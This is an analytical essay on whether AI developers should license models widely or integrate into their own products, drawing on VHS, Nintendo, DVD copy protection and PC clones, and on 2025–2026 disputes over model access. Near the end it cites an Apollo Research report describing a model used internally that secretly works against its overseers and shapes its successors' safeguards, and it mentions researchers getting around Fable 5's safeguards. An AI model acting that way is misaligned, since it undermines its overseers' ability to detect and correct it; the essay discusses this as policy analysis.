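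JVC built recorders for Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi until they could make their own, and it let its partners help refine the VHS format. Matsushita, JVC's parent company, publicly adopted VHS in January 1977. Toshiba, Sanyo and the American firm Zenith chose Betamax a month later. Forty brands had sold VHS recorders by 1984, compared with 12 for Betamax.

Betamax's share of combined Betamax and VHS production fell from 56 percent in 1977 to 40 percent in 1978, 20 percent in 1984 and 0.3 percent in 1988. Cusumano and colleagues found no lasting difference in price, features or picture quality that could explain the decline, and Betamax may have had the better picture. Manufacturing capacity mattered more. In 1978 Matsushita, which made VHS recorders, could build 100,000 a month, while all the Betamax makers combined could build 65,000. In the 1980s, rental shops stocked more films in the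 format that most of their customers owned, which gave new customers a reason to buy that format.

JVC gave up some control over quality to achieve this success. In February 1977, RCA asked Matsushita for a machine that could record a whole football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers, who doubled the recording time to four hours within two months. They did this by running the tape more slowly and recording on narrower tracks. JVC's staff called this a "bastardization" of VHS because it made the picture worse, and they refused to help. Matsushita proceeded without them and won RCA as a customer. About two years later, JVC was selling four-hour machines under its own name.

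The contest provides almost no evidence about safety, because a slightly blurred football game harms nobody. But a licensee did change the product against its inventor's wishes to win a large customer, and the inventor then made the same change. A licensee that held a model's weights could have the same reason to loosen the model's safeguards.

JVC received only part of the rewards from VHS. The format had 80 percent of video recorder production in 1984, but JVC made just 17 percent of the recorders. *How open is open enough* (West 2003) describes this as a basic tension for anyone who creates a standard, because getting others to adopt it means sharing the profits with them. An AI developer that licensed as generously as JVC might reach more people but have less money for safety research.

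### Atari and Nintendo

Atari sold its home games console at or below cost from 1977 and made its profit on the cartridges. In 1979, several of its programmers left to found Activision, the first independent company to make games for the console. The console ran any cartridge that fitted, and Atari's lawsuits against Activision failed. Many other companies then started making games without Atari's permission.

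The American video game market collapsed in 1983. Atari lost $356 million that year, and only five or six of the more than 130 significant games companies of 1982 survived. Mailland blames a crowded market and falling quality, made worse by a public outcry over sexually explicit games, in *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death*. Evans, Hagiu and Schmalensee (2006) leave the cause open in *Invisible Engines*, noting in their chapter on the industry, *PONG*, that some people at the time thought a fad had simply ended.

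Outside developers can't have been the only source of bad games on Atari's console, because Atari's own game based on the film *E.T.* has a reputation as the worst ever made. A rule that only Atari could make games wouldn't have guaranteed good ones. Atari also hadn't licensed the outside developers, so the closest equivalent in AI is an open-weight release.

When Nintendo brought its console to the United States in 1985, it wanted other companies' games but also wanted to choose which ones could run. It put a chip in every console that blocked any cartridge without a matching chip, which only Nintendo supplied. By 1987 Nintendo had 90 percent of the American console market. Its contracts went well beyond quality control, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, began to investigate. The table uses the terms that *PONG* describes, and its middle columns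 are a judgement about what each term could achieve.

| Nintendo's term | How it could protect quality | How it could hurt competitors | After the FTC's scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip in every approved cartridge | Kept out games that Nintendo hadn't approved | Kept out anyone who refused its terms | Nintendo kept it |
| Nintendo made all the cartridges | Let it check every game before sale | Gave it control of its competitors' supply | Nintendo dropped it |
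| No release on another console for two years | No obvious way | Left other consoles short of games | Nintendo dropped it |
| Nintendo set retail prices | No obvious way | Prevented games from competing on price | Nintendo dropped it |
| A 20 percent royalty | No obvious way | Raised the costs of firms that competed with its own games | Nintendo kept charging royalties |

Nintendo also limited each company to five new games a year. That may have encouraged them to make fewer, better games, but it also held back the most productive companies. Nintendo later let a few successful companies publish five more.

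Atari Games found a way around the chip. It became a Nintendo licensee in December 1987 but wanted to escape the terms. It couldn't work out Nintendo's secret program from the chips alone, so its lawyer obtained a copy from the US Copyright Office by falsely claiming that Atari Games was a defendant in a lawsuit and needed the program for the case. Atari Games then built its own chip that could unlock the console. In *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.*, Judge Rader (1992) upheld an order that stopped Atari Games from using Nintendo's program.

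As Mailland points out, the court accepted that taking a program apart to understand it can be legal. Atari Games lost largely because it had lied to get the code. A more honest or more skilful competitor might have lawfully bypassed the console's lock, and Nintendo couldn't have changed the lock in the millions of consoles already sold.

Nintendo won the market with an integrated console and strict licences for games. 3DO later licensed its hardware instead, and from 1993 firms such as Matsushita and Sanyo made consoles to its design and paid it royalties. Analysts praised the technology, but the machine cost $700 when competing consoles cost $150 to $200, and 3DO stopped selling console technology in 1996. The licensees probably had to make their profit on the machine, while an integrated company could sell its console at a loss and earn the money back on games.

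An AI developer can subsidise its own app in the same way, while an independent app maker has to pay for every token. Licensing widely therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer will win the market, even when its technology is good.

### DVDs and the discs that followed

Film companies feared that people would copy DVDs perfectly, so they scrambled the films on the discs. Player manufacturers received a licence with the unscrambling method and a secret key. The licence required them to guard both, but every film was safe only if all of them did.

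In 1999, programmers found that Xing, a small company that made a software player, had protected its decryption key poorly. They used the key to write a program that unscrambled films, and the program spread across the internet. The encryption method was also weak, so once people understood it, they could work out many of the other companies' keys.

Nobody could fix this. Film companies could have made new discs that Xing's key couldn't unlock, but that would have kept Xing's honest customers from watching new films without stopping people who had other keys. Discs already in shops and homes would have remained unprotected. An American court barred a magazine from publishing the program in 2000, but it couldn't recall the copies already in circulation.

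DVD still won the market. Eisenmann and colleagues use it as an example of a standard that several companies share. The format succeeded with the public because a great many companies could build players, and its copy protection failed for the same reason.

AACS, the copy protection for Blu-ray discs, arrived in 2006. Its designers assumed that some licensees would lose their keys, so they gave the sponsors a way to exclude a single player from future films without replacing the others. In a simplified system of eight players, each player has its own key, a key shared with one neighbour, a key shared with its half of the eight, and a key shared by all eight. Normally, a disc needs only one copy of the film's key, locked so that the key common to all eight opens it.

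If someone steals player 3's keys, new discs carry three locked copies instead. Players 5 to 8 can open one, players 1 and 2 can open another, and player 4 can open the last with its own key. Player 3 can't open any of them. With about a billion players, each would need only 31 keys, and excluding one player would take 30 locked copies. AACS uses a more efficient version of this method.

By early 2007, people had extracted AACS keys from software players, including the popular WinDVD. The group that runs AACS revoked the keys that spring, and WinDVD owners had to install an update before they could watch new films. Attackers published another working key within weeks. Films already released also stayed exposed, because revocation affects only new discs.

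AACS therefore replaced one permanent failure with a series of temporary ones. This was an improvement, but it depended on the sponsors acting quickly and on customers putting up with updates. Updating would have been much harder for owners of players without an internet connection, which gives a sponsor a reason to hesitate before revoking a popular product.

A hosted licence allows better control than AACS, the copy protection used on Blu-ray discs. Revoking a stolen AACS key protects only new discs, so the thief can go on using the key with old ones. Whoever runs a hosted model can refuse the next request from a stolen account at once, though the thief keeps any answers the model has already given. A copy of the weights is much more like a disc someone has already bought, because the developer can't easily cut off its use.

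### Clones of the PC and the Macintosh

IBM built its first personal computer in 1981 mostly from other companies' parts, including a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Microsoft kept the right to sell the operating system to other computer makers. The main obstacle to copying the machine was a small program that IBM owned. Compaq and others wrote their own versions of it, so they could sell compatible computers, or clones, without a licence from IBM.

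Clones soon outsold IBM's own PCs. In 1987, IBM tried to regain control with a new design that competitors would have to license, but a group of them created an alternative. The design that everyone could use had won, but IBM no longer controlled it. IBM eventually sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo.

Microsoft kept more control because every maker of a Windows PC needed its software, but it couldn't determine the quality of the whole machine. Hagiu argues in *Strategic Decisions for Multisided Platforms* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that PC makers have always constrained Windows, and that Apple's control of its own hardware limits its scale but lets it make better systems.

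A PC maker could also make Windows less secure. In 2014, Lenovo began selling some laptops with an advertising program called Superfish, which interfered with encrypted web connections. A flaw in the program could let an attacker imitate a bank's website without triggering a browser warning. After researchers publicised the danger in February 2015, Microsoft quickly updated its security software to remove Superfish. Microsoft could help fix the problem because it still had a direct connection to many of Lenovo's customers.

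Apple began licensing the Macintosh operating system only in 1995, when it let companies such as Power Computing sell computers that ran it. Apple hoped these companies would win customers from Windows, but they mostly took customers from Apple, including buyers of its more expensive machines. After Steve Jobs returned in 1997, Apple ended the programme and bought back Power Computing's licence for about $100 million in shares.

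Little evidence suggests that the Macintosh clones made users less safe, or that ending them made users safer. The licensees were most clearly at risk. Power Computing had built its business on Apple's software and lost that business soon after Apple decided that the competition was too expensive. An AI developer could likewise withdraw its model from an app maker whose coding tool outsold its own, and could give safety as the reason. Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether that reason was genuine.

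### The weakest licensee

A careless licensee does the most harm when all licensees guard the same secret, because one licensee's mistake can undo the work of all the careful ones. Matsushita's blurred recordings affected only the people who used them, but Xing's mistake exposed films that played on every other company's machines.

Suppose 100 companies hold copies of a model's weights. In a given year, 99 careful companies each have a 0.1 percent chance of having the weights stolen, and one careless company has a 20 percent chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one that year is about 28 percent.

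| Change | Chance of a theft within a year |
|---|---|
| None | 28 percent |
| The 99 careful companies halve their risk | 24 percent |
| The developer never licenses the careless company | 9 percent |

Leaving out the right company does far more good than improving the other 99, but it is hard to know in advance which one that is. Xing, for example, probably didn't look like the most important company in the film business. If nothing changed for five years, the chance that the weights had leaked would rise to about 80 percent.

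Suppose the same companies hold credentials for a hosted model instead. Thefts happen just as often, about 0.3 times a year on average, but the developer takes 30 days to notice each one and cancel the credentials, which ends the thieves' access. Thieves then have access for about nine days a year on average. The careless company is still the main source of danger.

Whether a sponsor can cut off one licensee without harming the rest matters more than how many licensees it has. Nintendo used a chip to control which games reached the public, but it couldn't change the chip after the sale. DVD's sponsors relied on contractual promises, backed by keys they couldn't usefully cancel. AACS came closest to giving sponsors a technical way to cut off one licensee at a time, and a well-run hosted licence can come closer still.

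The same control is useful against competitors. The DVD licence also required players to enforce region codes, which stopped a disc sold in one region from playing in another. This helped film companies charge different prices in different countries but did not protect against piracy. Nintendo had a lock that could keep bad games off its console, but it also had a rule that kept good ones from being released on other consoles.

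Nintendo's case is also a reason for some optimism, because it gave up the two-year rule and its control of prices but kept its chip. A regulator could similarly let an AI developer check identities and suspend accounts, while banning terms that prevent app makers from using competing models. Some terms would be harder to judge. A developer that insists on reading all of an app maker's traffic may catch criminals, but it also learns which of the app maker's features are worth copying.

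### How far the comparison goes

These are only a handful of contests, remembered because they ended dramatically, and it is easy to find a pattern in cases picked after the event. VHS and the PC suggest that wide licensing wins, but the less familiar cases of 3DO and the Macintosh clones suggest that it can fail, so even this small group gives mixed evidence about adoption. Boudreau's study of handheld computers offers more systematic evidence that access speeds up innovation, but like these contests, it provides little evidence about safety.

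AI also lacks some of the pressures that decided the older contests. People who bought a video recorder needed shops and friends to have the same kind of tapes, so a small lead for VHS drew in more buyers. A person can use Claude even if everyone else uses ChatGPT, and many app makers can switch models or use several. *Winners take some* (2013) argues that several standards are more likely to survive when converting between them is cheap. A developer might therefore be able to license cautiously without disappearing as Betamax did.

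The most important difference between these contests and AI is the size of the harm. Bad cartridges wasted people's money, and copied discs cost film companies sales. AACS could take a few weeks to replace a leaked key because one more pirated film made little difference. If a model's safeguards against biological weapons failed for that long, a single user might do damage that no later revocation could reverse.

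## Market concentration and dependence on a few suppliers

Several of those older contests left one format or company with most of the market, and the same could happen in frontier AI. "Concentration" can mean three different situations, and licensing and integration affect each differently.

| Situation | Main danger | Effect of broad licensing | Effect of vertical integration |
|---|---|---|---|
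| Few firms can train a frontier model | Those firms gain economic and political power | Unclear: fees can keep a small developer alive or help the leader pull ahead | Raises it if newcomers must also build popular apps to reach customers |
| One firm owns several layers, such as the data centres, the model and the app | Foreclosure of competing products | Lowers it for as long as the licences last | Raises it by definition |
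| Many products depend on one model | They fail together | Raises it, often without users knowing | One very popular product can have the same effect |

If the best developer licensed its model to every maker of hospital software, no single firm would dominate that market, but every hospital would depend on the same model.

### Why there may be only a few developers

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) attributes the pressure towards few developers mainly to costs. Training a frontier model is expensive, but each extra answer is cheap, and the same model can check code, plan holidays and give health advice. A developer with more customers can therefore have a lower training cost per customer. The computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and such spending had been roughly tripling each year.

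Suppose all developers together have $90 billion a year left after running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each of them $10 billion. The market can then support nine developers. If the $90 billion doubles every year but the cost of staying at the frontier triples, the market can support six after one year, four after two and two after three. If the money left over grew faster than the cost, the number would rise. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would happen.

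They also fear that the market will tip, with a small lead growing until one firm dominates. Users tend to stay with the product they know, their conversations provide some training data, and a developer with a better internal model can build the next one faster. Network effects, which helped VHS, are weaker in this market.

No single firm has taken over the market so far. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and Microsoft, accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI, and Google had 7 percent. By September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land. These two figures count different things and don't measure spending, but they don't suggest that one firm has the market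 to itself.

Market shares also vary widely by use. OpenAI's models account for only about 5 percent of traffic in Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, its chief executive said in Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026).

A developer that stopped licensing its model would still need chips to train and run it. Most developers use data-centre graphics chips for this, and one bank estimated in February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for them.

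Korinek and Vipra warn that developers in a race may cut corners on safety research, and that governments may have to put safety ahead of competition if AI becomes dangerous enough. This warning is about competition between developers, and it doesn't imply that they should own the apps too, since competition between deployers made products safer in some of Tsoy's examples. A government could accept a small number of developers and still want them to license their models widely.

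### What a merger gains and what it gives up

When separate companies develop and deploy a model, each adds its own profit margin to the price. A merger removes the developer's licence fee but may also tie the deployer's app to one model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) compares these two effects.

In their economic model, a developer licenses an AI model to one deployer, which puts effort into adapting it for users. More effort makes the deployer's app better and increases its use. In the second period, a rival developer offers its own AI model at a low fee, and the deployer can switch. The deployer's experience makes the first AI model easier to adapt again, but the tools and documents the first developer published also make the rival's easier to adapt.

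The deployer's best effort in the first period is

(1 + η)(θ − w)/2c

where θ is its revenue per unit of use, w is the licence fee, c is the cost of adaptation and η is the developer's openness, meaning how much it publishes to help with adaptation. A merged firm pays no fee, so w disappears. In one of the paper's numerical examples, revenue is 5 and the fee is 2.5, so the merger doubles effort in the first period.

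In the second period, the merged firm has to keep using its own model. A separate deployer could switch to the rival, and in this example the published material would cut the cost of adapting the rival's model by 60 percent. The merged firm has only its experience to set against that. The paper's formulas give these results for three strengths of experience:

| | Separate firms | Merged, experience cuts cost by 24% | Merged, by 48% | Merged, by 53% |
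|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in the first period | 3.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Effort in the second period | 14.1 | 8.2 | 12.1 | 13.3 |
| Joint profit of developer and deployer | 43 | 36 | 46 | 49 |
| Users' gain | 104 | 53 | 93 | 108 |

The merger is profitable for the two firms once experience saves them about 44 percent, but users gain only when it saves more than about 52 percent. Between those figures, merging would benefit the firms and hurt their users. If experience saves even more, a separate deployer would stay with the first developer anyway. Merging then removes the fee without giving anything up, so both the firms and the users gain.

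Licensing can also make a deployer dependent on the developer. Once experience becomes valuable enough, the separate developer in this example cuts its openness by almost four fifths to make it harder for the deployer to leave. Some of the material it holds back might have helped the deployer find faults.

Xu and colleagues measure quality and use, not safety, and they assume that the two developers' models are equally capable. The choice of model could matter more for safety than their analysis suggests. If a rival produced a model that invented fewer drug doses, an independent medical app could switch to it, while a merged one would have to wait for its owner to improve its own model. But a merged firm might still be able to use the rival's model for part of its work, and in an extension of their analysis, such a firm serves users better than one that can't.

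### Developers that cut off competitors

A licence protects a deployer only until the developer ends it. Coding tools provide the clearest cases because the developers sell their own, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The table draws on The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), and a trade commentary, State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026).

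| Developer and customer | Stated or reported reason | Commercial interest | What the customer did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025 | OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, and computing capacity was short | Windsurf competed with Claude Code | Promoted Google's Gemini at a discount |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI's use of Claude for benchmarking | The two firms sell competing models | Had its own models to use |
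| Anthropic and xAI, January 2026 | xAI was using Claude to build a rival coding product | xAI competes with Anthropic | Sped up work on its own coding models |
| OpenAI and Cursor, August 2026 | Elon Musk's companies had broken earlier contracts | Cursor competes with Codex | Kept Claude, Grok and its own models |

Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting its access to Claude models, and didn't claim that Windsurf was unsafe. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", which was planning to buy Windsurf. That sale then collapsed, and Cognition, another start-up, bought Windsurf in July. On the day of the deal, Cognition's head announced that Windsurf would have full access to the latest Claude models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The quick return of access suggests that Windsurf's prospective owner had mattered more to Anthropic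 than the shortage of computing capacity.

A Windsurf executive told TechTalks that use hadn't fallen significantly during the gap in Claude access, although getting Claude back was users' most common request (*Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact*, 2025).

The public has more to lose from a ban on benchmarking. Developers compare their models with competitors' partly to sell more, but the same access lets them test each other's safeguards. A developer that bans commercial comparisons should still find a way to allow safety testing.

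OpenAI had a better safety argument for withdrawing its models from Cursor. SpaceX, which now includes xAI and the former Twitter, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said Twitter had broken a contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and refused to provide its next model, Astra. According to State of AI, OpenAI had said earlier in August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework.

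The decision also suited OpenAI's business. The consultancy IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that it made access to models a way to compete and strengthened Codex. OpenAI tells developers who want its models inside Cursor to use their own API key or the Codex extension. Both options give OpenAI a direct relationship with each developer, which helps it monitor and sell to them. But the answers still appear inside SpaceX's software, so this arrangement only partly addresses a worry about SpaceX itself.

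Anthropic had similar grounds to leave Cursor, because its terms ban customers from building competing products, but it promised more computing for Claude inside Cursor instead. State of AI suggests it did so because Cursor brings it a lot of revenue and because it has rented computing from SpaceX since May. Anthropic hasn't given a reason. If the rented computing influenced this decision, then a developer's dependence on one supplier made it less willing to enforce its terms against that supplier's other businesses. That reluctance would matter a great deal if the terms concerned misuse.

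Cursor could withstand losing a supplier that handled 5 percent of its traffic. Since July, it had also offered Grok 4.5, which it built with SpaceX's AI division. A small app maker with one supplier and a week's notice might have to close. European law wouldn't help it much, because the EU's rules on switching cloud providers only protect customers who choose to leave, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

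Korinek and Vipra suggest that regulators may need to ban undue discrimination between customers, as American law does for electricity companies. Such a rule might have helped Windsurf, because Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, which made a similar product. But a strict ban could also rule out programmes like Project Glasswing, which gave a dangerous model to vetted defenders first, since Korinek and Vipra list unequal early access to models as a competition concern. A workable rule would let a developer refuse customers on safety grounds that it had published in advance and applied to everyone, including companies that don't compete with it.

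### Where the customers go

A company that loses access to a closed model, or fears losing it, can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. No developer can then monitor the company's requests, and the company can monitor only its own users.

Both coding tools moved some way in this direction in late 2025, when Cursor released a model called Composer and Windsurf released SWE-1.5. KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* reported that both ran on Chinese models, after developers noticed Chinese text in code that Cursor had generated. Willison's *Introducing SWE-1.5* was more cautious, noting that Windsurf mentioned an unnamed "leading open-source base model" and that Cursor also didn't seem willing to share such details. A later version, Composer 2.5, runs on Cursor's own infrastructure, according to a reply in the Cursor forum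 thread *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled*.

The timing doesn't suggest that cut-offs were the main cause. Windsurf had regained Claude months before it released SWE-1.5, and OpenAI was still supplying Cursor when Composer appeared. Speed was one attraction. Windsurf advertised SWE-1.5 as 13 times faster than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Only xAI is known to have responded to a cut-off by speeding up work on its own models, and it was already a model developer.

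In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and building up American open models. American models might reduce the fear of Chinese influence, but their developers couldn't monitor downloaded copies any better.

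A developer that sells only its own products permanently refuses to license its model to app makers, so some of them will turn to open-weight models. This is a serious problem for the safety case for integration, because no developer can monitor products built on open weights. Suppose 100 app makers use a developer's hosted model. If it stops licensing, and 60 move to other hosted models, 30 move to open weights and 10 close, then developers lose the ability to monitor 30 products.

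How much harm this does depends on the products and on how capable the open-weight models are. A restaurant-booking app built on open weights poses little danger, but a coding agent that can find security flaws is riskier. Companies that make such agents also tend to have the skills to run their own models.

### When many products share one model

On 24 June 2025, a fault at OpenAI reduced the availability of its models in Cursor for 36 minutes, according to IsDown's *OpenAI Models are Experiencing an Outage* (2025). Cursor could only wait for OpenAI to fix it. This was a minor incident in one product, so it shows how a developer's fault can disrupt an app that uses its models, but not how often many products fail together.

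Products that share a model can fail at the same time, even if each is as reliable as it would be otherwise. Suppose a hospital's triage tool, a bank's fraud filter and a city's dispatch software are each unavailable for nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, all three will be down together for a small fraction of a second a year on average. If every failure comes from the same hosted model, they will be down together for the full nine hours. A city that loses all three at once has fewer ways to cope than one that loses them at different times.

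Wrong answers can spread in the same way, and they are harder to notice than an outage. Suppose a medical app gives a wrong dose in 20 of every 1,000 answers, and a second AI product checks them. If the checker misses one error in ten, 2 wrong doses get through. If it runs on the same model as the app and so makes many of the same mistakes, it might miss six in ten, and 12 get through. A hospital could buy the two products from different companies without learning that they share a model.

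A government order can also remove a shared model from every product at once, as the US order on Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026.

Licensing creates more of these shared dependencies, but it also makes it easier to prepare for them. During the fault in June 2025, Cursor's users could choose a model from another developer. A first-party product normally runs only on its own developer's models, so its users have to switch to a different product. For this kind of harm, the safest arrangement is probably to have several developers who all license their models, and app makers who test a second model before they need it. That testing costs money, and many app makers will put it off because, as for the deployer in Xu and colleagues' model, most of what a team learns about one model may not carry over to another.

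### Who could slow dangerous development

Another argument for keeping the layers apart concerns loss of control. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a forum post, argues that AI would be easiest to slow down if each layer of the industry had one company and no company owned more than one layer. One firm would make chips, another would write operating systems, a third would collect data, a fourth would train models and a fifth would fine-tune them. There would be no race because no firm would have competitors in its layer. Any firm that became frightened could also make further progress harder for the others, because they would have no other supplier.

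Suppose each of five companies has an independent 20 percent chance of being cautious enough to act. The chance that at least one acts is 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single firm that owns everything. The real difference would be smaller, because all five would profit from the same boom and might share the same blind spots. The post also concedes that one company probably couldn't stop development completely.

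A commenter on the post replies that a centralised industry is easier to control, because if most of the work passes through a few hubs, whoever controls them can halt the rest. The commenter adds that profits will probably gather at the same hubs, so the companies there will have the most money to resist regulation.

Which argument is stronger depends on who is supposed to slow AI development. A capable government would rather inspect one company than five. If the government is slow to act, or is itself competing to develop AI, it helps to have several companies that can each refuse. Companies can also refuse for selfish reasons, as Anthropic did with Windsurf, so some of the delays would have nothing to do with danger.

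Neither argument strongly supports broad licensing as developers practise it today. The post's plan works only if there is no alternative supplier, and today there are several for nearly everything except the most advanced chips. Cursor still had Claude and Grok when OpenAI announced its withdrawal, and OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic refusing the Pentagon's terms. An app maker that stopped buying from a reckless developer would have even less effect, because the developer would have thousands of other customers.

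## When the best models stay inside the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI have each refused to supply particular competitors, but a developer could also refuse everyone. It could use its strongest model only for its own work, or build the model into its own products without selling API access. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that in November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold. People at both companies were debating whether future frontier models should ever be released, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

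### The case for withholding

The safety argument for keeping a model in-house has four steps:

1. Outsiders with access to a model can use it to cause harm, or copy its abilities through distillation.
2. The safeguards on a model that outsiders can use sometimes fail.
3. For the most capable models, a single failure could be disastrous.
4. Withholding the model prevents such failures and creates no equally serious danger of its own.

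There is good evidence for the first two steps. Criminals resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Azure, and Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. Copying is also hard to stop. A former Anthropic researcher said distillation is basically impossible to prevent completely, according to 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese summary of a 17 August 2026 report in The Information.

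The third step depends on the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, rated the company's new model, Astra, at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If such a model's safeguards stop 99.9 percent of serious misuse attempts, and criminals make 1,000 independent attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent.

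OpenAI nevertheless chose to release Astra with stronger safeguards. Because OpenAI earns money by selling its models, its decision is only weak evidence that release was safe. But it does show that a developer can accept the first three steps of the argument without accepting the conclusion.

If OpenAI cut the 1,000 attempts to 10 by selling such a model only to vetted customers, the chance of a success would fall to about 1 percent. OpenAI already limits some abilities to approved experts through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind model for the life sciences, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

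Keeping a model inside the developer's own products helps more if the product is narrow. A drug-design service that returns only a list of promising molecules would reveal much less about its model than a chatbot does. Mills reported that some people see this as a solution, in which the best models stay inside the companies and outsiders use products built on them for science, mathematics and office work.

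Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of the model.

### Profit as a reason to withhold

A developer might also keep its best model to itself because that pays better. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a newsletter article from July 2026, argued that the right strategy depends on the size of the developer's lead. A developer that is far ahead should sell access at a high price. If several developers have equally capable models, the price of access falls and most of the profit goes to whoever makes the best products. A developer with a narrow lead, as OpenAI and Anthropic then had, might do best to save its model for products that nobody else could build.

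Some customers thought this had already begun. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it quietly reduced the model's performance on tasks related to building AI software or hardware, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. After complaints, it agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. Anthropic said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries and rival developers from using Claude to improve their own technology, but app makers suspected that it wanted to protect its own products.

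In April, the investor Martin Casado predicted that soon only the companies that make the most powerful models would have access to them, while everyone else would get smaller, distilled versions. Casado sits on the board of Cursor, so he had reason to worry about this and to complain publicly.

As 龙 notes, Anthropic and OpenAI may weaken a model for customers on safety grounds without weakening the version that runs their own products. That can be reasonable if the danger comes from customers, but it also gives the developer's products an advantage. Still, developers have strong commercial reasons to keep selling access to their models. API sales were a core part of Anthropic's revenue of about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and cutting off competitors could bring a large antitrust investigation.

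Sam Altman rejected the idea of withholding AI technology in a July interview. Big Technology reported that he said he wanted to put it "in everyone's hands" and called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". He returned to the subject in August, and TechRadar took his remarks as a reference to Anthropic's Dario Amodei in *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*.

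Altman's statement has some value because he made it publicly and customers can hold him to it. But it doesn't establish when or with whom OpenAI will share a model. Later in the summer OpenAI refused to supply Astra to Cursor, and by November it was holding back stronger models that it had struggled to make safe enough for release.

### What outsiders can't test

Outsiders have found many of the faults in models on sale, including the teddy bear's advice about knives and the gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but they can't test a model that only its developer can use. Rare faults also take longer to appear when only employees use a model. If a fault occurs once in every 10 million requests, 3,000 employees making 100 requests a day each would trigger it about once a month. A public product that handles a billion requests a day would produce it about 100 times on the first day, although each failure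 might hurt someone.

The variety of users also matters. Developers can generate plenty of internal traffic with AI agents (OpenAI used 10,000 of them on one mathematical problem), but agents and engineers represent the public as poorly as the twenty companies that first received GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model that never leaves the company also misses some formal checks. OpenAI tests a model before its staff start using it, and monitors all of this internal use, during which the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before releasing a model to the public, OpenAI runs more safety tests and publishes the results for its most advanced models. Outside organisations test the most capable ones, 日本時事新聞 reported. These outside tests come after staff have started using the model, and a withheld model might never undergo them.

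A developer can let outsiders investigate without selling the model. After the security breach that OpenAI's agents caused in July, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research each published its own investigation. The weakness of this method is that the developer decides whom to invite, when, and what they see.

Amodei suggested a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (December 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed also requiring that the public have been using the model for at least 90 days.

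This rule would give a developer a strong reason to make its models fit for release, and would give everyone else time to find faults. It would work best for faults that are common and not too harmful, such as flattery. It looks much riskier for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because public use would give attackers 90 days to get past the safeguards. For such a model, requiring vetted outside testers instead of the general public would keep much of the benefit.

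### Exclusive access and power

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes how internal use could become dangerous without anyone outside noticing. A developer uses its best model for AI research and produces a better model, which does the research faster. If one of these models secretly worked against its overseers, it could help design its successors and their safeguards. Even if every model behaved well, the developer could get far ahead of everyone else.

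Suppose two developers start with equally capable models. One uses its own unreleased models for research and triples its models' abilities each year, while the other uses only models on sale and doubles its models' abilities each year. After three years, the first developer's models have improved 27-fold and the second's eightfold. These rates are invented, and research could get harder as it advances, which would shrink the gap. But if the first developer released nothing, the public would have little idea that the gap existed.

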